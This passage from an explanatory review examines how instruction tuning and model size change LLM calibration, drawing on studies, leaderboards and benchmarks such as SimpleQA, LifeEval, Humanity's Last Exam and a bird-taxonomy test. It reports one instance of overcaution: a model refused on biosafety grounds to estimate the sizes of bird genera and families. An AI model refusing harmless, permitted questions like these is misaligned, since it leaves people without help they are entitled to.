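With chains of thought, tuning lowered the calibration error, most of all in the smallest model. Calibration error ignores direction, so it hides most of the change on these problems, where base models were generally underconfident and tuned models overconfident. Mean confidence minus accuracy rose from about −0.23 to +0.10 in the 4B model, a shift of 0.33. The shift was also 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.36 in the 14B. Tuning thus pushed all three toward overconfidence by similar amounts, and the larger models ended up more overconfident partly because they had started out less underconfident. These shifts are exact only if each model errs in the same direction at every confidence level.

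The results for one-word answers are harder to believe. The tuned models' calibration errors were between 0.94 and 0.95, so at most about 6% of their answers can have been right. When answering in full sentences, the same models could have been right on about half of the questions.

A fault in processing the responses may be the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a single word, so they discarded responses with more than 15 characters before the first line break. But a tuned Qwen3 model can begin its reasoning with a short marker on its own line. Fifty such responses would pass the filter and look like the same wrong answer.

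The three models are from one family, span less than a fourfold range of sizes, and were tested on one set of questions. Within those limits, the results fit the broader plots. The base models' calibration errors were small and similar for direct answers, and the larger models did not lose noticeably less calibration.

### Uncertainty over longer passages

Sampled confidence works for questions with a short final answer. For longer text, Cao and colleagues measure the gap between a model's entropy per token as it writes ($H$) and its prediction loss per token on human text ($L$). If $H$ is larger, the model is too uncertain and its writing tends to become incoherent, while if $L$ is larger, the writing tends to become repetitive. Neither quantity depends on whether the text is factually correct.

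Base models from four families were given the first 128 tokens of 5,000 encyclopedia passages, stories and programs, and continued each one for up to 1,024 tokens. The models grew more uncertain as they wrote. They could still be well calibrated on short answers, because the errors need time to build up. This buildup might help explain why base models' chains of thought disagree so often, although neither study tested that.

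The slow overall improvement with size hides differences between model families. In the next table, a more negative exponent means faster improvement.

| Material | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | about 0.0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | about 0.0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Computer code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

In the newer families, a model ten times larger would have about 26% less error on prose and 55% less on code. In the older ones, the reduction would be close to zero on prose and 37% on code. Cao and colleagues suspect that better training data, especially late in pre-training, explains the difference between generations. If so, these figures don't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

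The predictions come from a simple model of how errors accumulate. A token that appeared only once in training is unfamiliar, and if the model happens to write one, everything after it may go wrong. When the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token changes with the number of training tokens $m$ as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For prose, it is close to 1, which puts the exponent near zero, because more training text keeps bringing in new rare words. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

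Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of material are too few to confirm the explanation. The explanation also depends on the assumption that training data grows with model size. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the prediction does not strictly apply to them.

The researchers then compared the base models with their instruction-tuned versions in every family except Pythia, which has none. In Qwen2.5, tuning lowered entropy most in the larger models and left the largest with too little. It also raised prediction loss on human text more in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

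An invented example shows how this complicates the idea of losing calibration. Suppose $H - L$ is 0.5 in both a small and a large base model, and tuning changes it to 0.1 in the small model and −0.3 in the large one. Calibration error, the absolute value of $H - L$, falls by 0.4 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, even though $H - L$ itself changes twice as much in the large model (0.8 against 0.4).

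Instruction tuning appeared to increase calibration error in the Llama 3 models rather than reduce it, but Cao and colleagues suspect that their software split text into tokens incorrectly for those models.

Another test lowered the temperature of the base models, which reduces entropy without further training. The temperature that brought entropy and loss into balance was similar at every size, so the base models had needed about the same correction. The stronger effect in the larger Qwen2.5 models therefore came from the tuning itself.

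## Frontier models and their smaller versions

Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. Developers rarely publish how well calibrated these models were before tuning, but OpenAI published this for GPT-4 in 2023. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's option probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, compared with 0.074 for the tuned model. Tuning therefore added 0.067 to the error and multiplied it by more than ten, though the ratio is unreliable because the base error is so close to zero.

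GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is lower than the 0.109 to 0.421 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in tuned open models, but overconfidence can raise ECE less in a model that makes fewer errors. OpenAI's reliability diagram includes the probabilities of all four options. If the ECE does too, a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE of half its error rate. GPT-4 got 85.5% of the English MMLU questions right in another of OpenAI's tests, so certainty about every answer would give it an ECE of about 0.073. The tuned model was not that certain, since the diagram shows answers at intermediate probabilities, and the subset may have been harder than the full test. Still, its calibration may have been about as bad as if it had been certain of every answer.

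This result shows that scale alone does not remove the problem. GPT-4's base version was almost perfectly calibrated, but tuning still made it clearly worse, as it had with the Anthropic models that Kadavath and colleagues studied. However, OpenAI's figures cover only one model, so they can't show how the effect changes with size. They would be consistent with calibration error rising by 0.03 or by 0.30 in a smaller model tuned the same way.

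### What a tuned model's probability means

There is also a dispute about whether GPT-4 became overconfident in any ordinary sense. With a suitable prompt, a base model's probability for an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, whereas a tuned model's probability is the chance that it will give that answer. A helpful assistant that estimates A has an 80% chance of being right should still answer A every time, perhaps adding "probably". A reliability diagram would then show overconfidence even though the estimate was correct.

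In GPT-4's diagram, calibration after tuning was much better at probabilities of 10% to 40% than at 60% to 90%. Exaggerated preferences among four options would produce this pattern without any other cause. Suppose a model gives the options probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, and a temperature of 2.5 would correct these to about 0.46, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.13. The top option was too high by 0.29, while the others were too low by only about 0.10 each, because they share the difference.

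If tuning had changed only the model's choice of what to say, its stated percentages should still be accurate. P(True) is a weaker test of this, since it also makes the model choose between two replies. The evidence from stated percentages is mixed. Tuning made them worse calibrated in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but better calibrated in most of the cases that Proskurina and colleagues tested. A change in what the model chooses to say may well explain much of the damage to option probabilities, but it can't explain a tuned model being right only half the time when it states 95% confidence.

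The two kinds of probability would still coincide if developers tuned models with a proper score, such as the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute their DPO model's miscalibration to the lack of such a score. Tuning without one complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model that learned more thoroughly to give its preferred answer every time would appear to lose more calibration, even if it could still estimate its chances of being right equally well.

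### Larger and smaller models from one developer

In early comparisons of OpenAI's tuned models, the more capable ones appeared better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which the models gave an average probability of 0.96, GPT-4 got 93% right and GPT-3.5 got 55%. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. However, if GPT-3.5 gave most of its answers such high probabilities, the 55% would be close to its overall accuracy, and GPT-4 could have done better just because it knew more medicine.

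Chhikara (2025) made a broader comparison of nine tuned models in *Mind the Confidence Gap*. Chhikara lists their sizes as 8 billion to more than a trillion parameters, but the 8 billion for GPT-4o mini is an assumption. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA benchmark, 2,922 from FaVIQ and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

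| Test and models | Accuracy, small → large | ECE, small → large | Gain in accuracy | Fall in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 8.5% → 35.1% | 0.750 → 0.450 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| SimpleQA, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 4.8% → 12.7% | 0.810 → 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| FaVIQ, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 47.2% → 56.2% | 0.426 → 0.315 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| FaVIQ, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 30.9% → 45.0% | 0.587 → 0.463 | 0.141 | 0.124 |
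| TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 81.1% → 89.7% | 0.104 → 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 67.4% → 82.9% | 0.221 → 0.070 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

The larger model had the lower ECE in every comparison. On average, its accuracy was higher by 0.136 and its ECE lower by 0.128, as Shen's explanation predicts for models that state about the same confidence. Only GPT-4o, on SimpleQA and FaVIQ, had a larger improvement in ECE than its accuracy accounts for, and the difference was just 0.02 to 0.03. That difference is uncertain because models declined to answer some questions, and it is unclear whether the ECE includes those questions.

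Chhikara instead concludes that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty, based partly on a second experiment in which the models chose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.4% and its ECE fell to 0.037. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose to 47.4%, but its ECE was still 0.320. GPT-4o's lower ECE may come from its higher accuracy rather than from better self-judgment. Accuracy plus ECE comes to 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, so both models seem to have stated an average confidence of a little under 80%, which happened to be close to GPT-4o's accuracy.

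On TriviaQA, the added options raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.6% but also raised its ECE, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but this is unlikely because overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.044 at that accuracy. GPT-4o must have been underconfident on many answers, probably because its confidence did not rise as much as its accuracy. The sample answers in the prompt may have kept its confidence low, since they gave a confidence of 91 that Paris is the capital of France and 81 that Irvine is in California.

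### When accuracy is nearly equal

In the LifeEval test, Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death. The models below all had accuracies between 53% and 54.4%, so differences in their ECE must come almost entirely from differences in confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Effect of difficulty on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
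| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |

The last column shows how fast overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A value of 0 means that confidence falls as quickly as the chance of being right, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was thus about equally confident whether its guess had to fall within one year of the true age or within twenty, even though the second is much easier.

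Google's and Anthropic's larger models were clearly better calibrated than their smaller ones, and differences in accuracy cannot explain the gap. But Michael and colleagues classed the larger models as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the smaller ones as chat models. Haiku 3 also came out a year before Sonnet 4.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base model as V3, so the two are equal in size. Their ECEs differ by 0.093, which is more than the difference between the two Gemini models. Reasoning training could therefore account for the whole Gemini difference, even if size had no effect. Llama 3.1 is the study's only pair of sizes that doesn't include a reasoning model, and its larger model had the higher ECE.

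On the study's easier tests, which covered school science and reading comprehension, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B were consistently underconfident. Michael and colleagues attribute this exception to the model's much smaller size.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* includes more recent models. The exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Models answer each question and state how confident they are in the answer. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, so the result is at least as high as the ECE from the same bins.

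By late 2026, the leaderboard gave both accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. Averages within three ranges of accuracy show a familiar pattern:

| Accuracy range | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 86 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 79 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 86 |

From the lowest range to the highest, accuracy rose by 34.9 points and calibration error fell by 35.4. On average, the best models were about as confident as the worst, and were better calibrated because they were right more often. Individual models differed from this pattern a good deal. Two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51, so something besides accuracy made the first much more cautious.

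The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists some of Scale AI's results from February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49. Claude had the lowest error despite being much less accurate than Gemini, so it was probably less confident. The list has only one model per developer, so it can't be used to compare sizes. The later leaderboard includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model that Anthropic places below Opus 5.5, and gives its accuracy as 46.1% but doesn't report its calibration error.

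The University of Sydney (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 25.3%, and the leaderboard entry with that accuracy has a calibration error of 50. GPT-5 Pro was therefore about six points more accurate with almost the same error, which suggests that its confidence was also higher. The Pro version spends more computation on each answer, so this isn't a clean comparison of sizes either.

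The way the organisers chose the questions makes these errors look worse. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if several frontier models of the time had failed it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong, a problem Lerch and colleagues described as the forecaster's dilemma. The effect is strongest for the models used for screening, so some of the later improvement may come from testing models that were not used for screening.

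Errors in the answer key may add to the problem. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and counted as overconfident, and a stronger model should give the right answer more often.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an index of risky behaviour in which miscalibration on this exam is one of six measures. If calibration error falls almost point for point as accuracy rises, a model can improve on this measure by answering more questions correctly, without becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

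### How flat confidence can win

Lower ECE can also come from confidence that barely changes. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, DanRKAlex (2026) asked six tuned models how many members various bird genera, families and orders have. For each group, a model gave a middle estimate, a low estimate with a 10% chance that the true number was below it, and a high estimate with a 10% chance that the true number was above it. The right answers came from a standard list of the world's birds. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

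GPT-4o ranked first on ECE. Its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied across kinds of question, and the two happened to match. DanRKAlex considers this ranking misleading. Like the model in Pavlovic's example that always answers "cat", GPT-4o could get a low ECE even if its confidence didn't indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Haiku sometimes treated a genus and the larger family that contains it as the same size, but the two Sonnet models and Opus did not.

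The larger Claude model, Opus, did better on only some measures. In a related post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, Sonnet 5 gave coherent and correct estimates in 22 of 28 cases and Opus in 19. Sonnet was better calibrated on groups whose classification is settled, and Opus on disputed ones such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks. With only 54 estimates per model, these differences may be due to chance. DanRKAlex calculated that distinguishing Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000. Claude Fable 5, which could have extended the comparison upward, refused to answer on biosafety grounds.

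### From a gap between versions to a loss

Of these comparisons, only OpenAI's GPT-4 result includes a base model. Developers seldom release the base versions of frontier models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could therefore measure how GPT-5.2's confidence changes when an answer appears to be its own, but not how much of that change comes from tuning. Names such as mini, Flash and Haiku indicate a cheaper version but not its size. The developer may also have distilled that version from the larger model, as Alibaba and Google did in their open families, or tuned it on different data.

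How to read these figures depends on how well calibrated the missing base models were. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.30 higher than GPT-4o's. If both base models' stated confidence was well calibrated, tuning raised the smaller model's ECE by about 0.30 more than the larger one's. But Proskurina and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of about 0.48 on every test. If the base versions of both OpenAI models did the same, and were as accurate as the tuned versions, their ECEs would have been about 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for GPT-4o. Tuning would then have raised the two ECEs by nearly the same amount, 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.32 for the larger.
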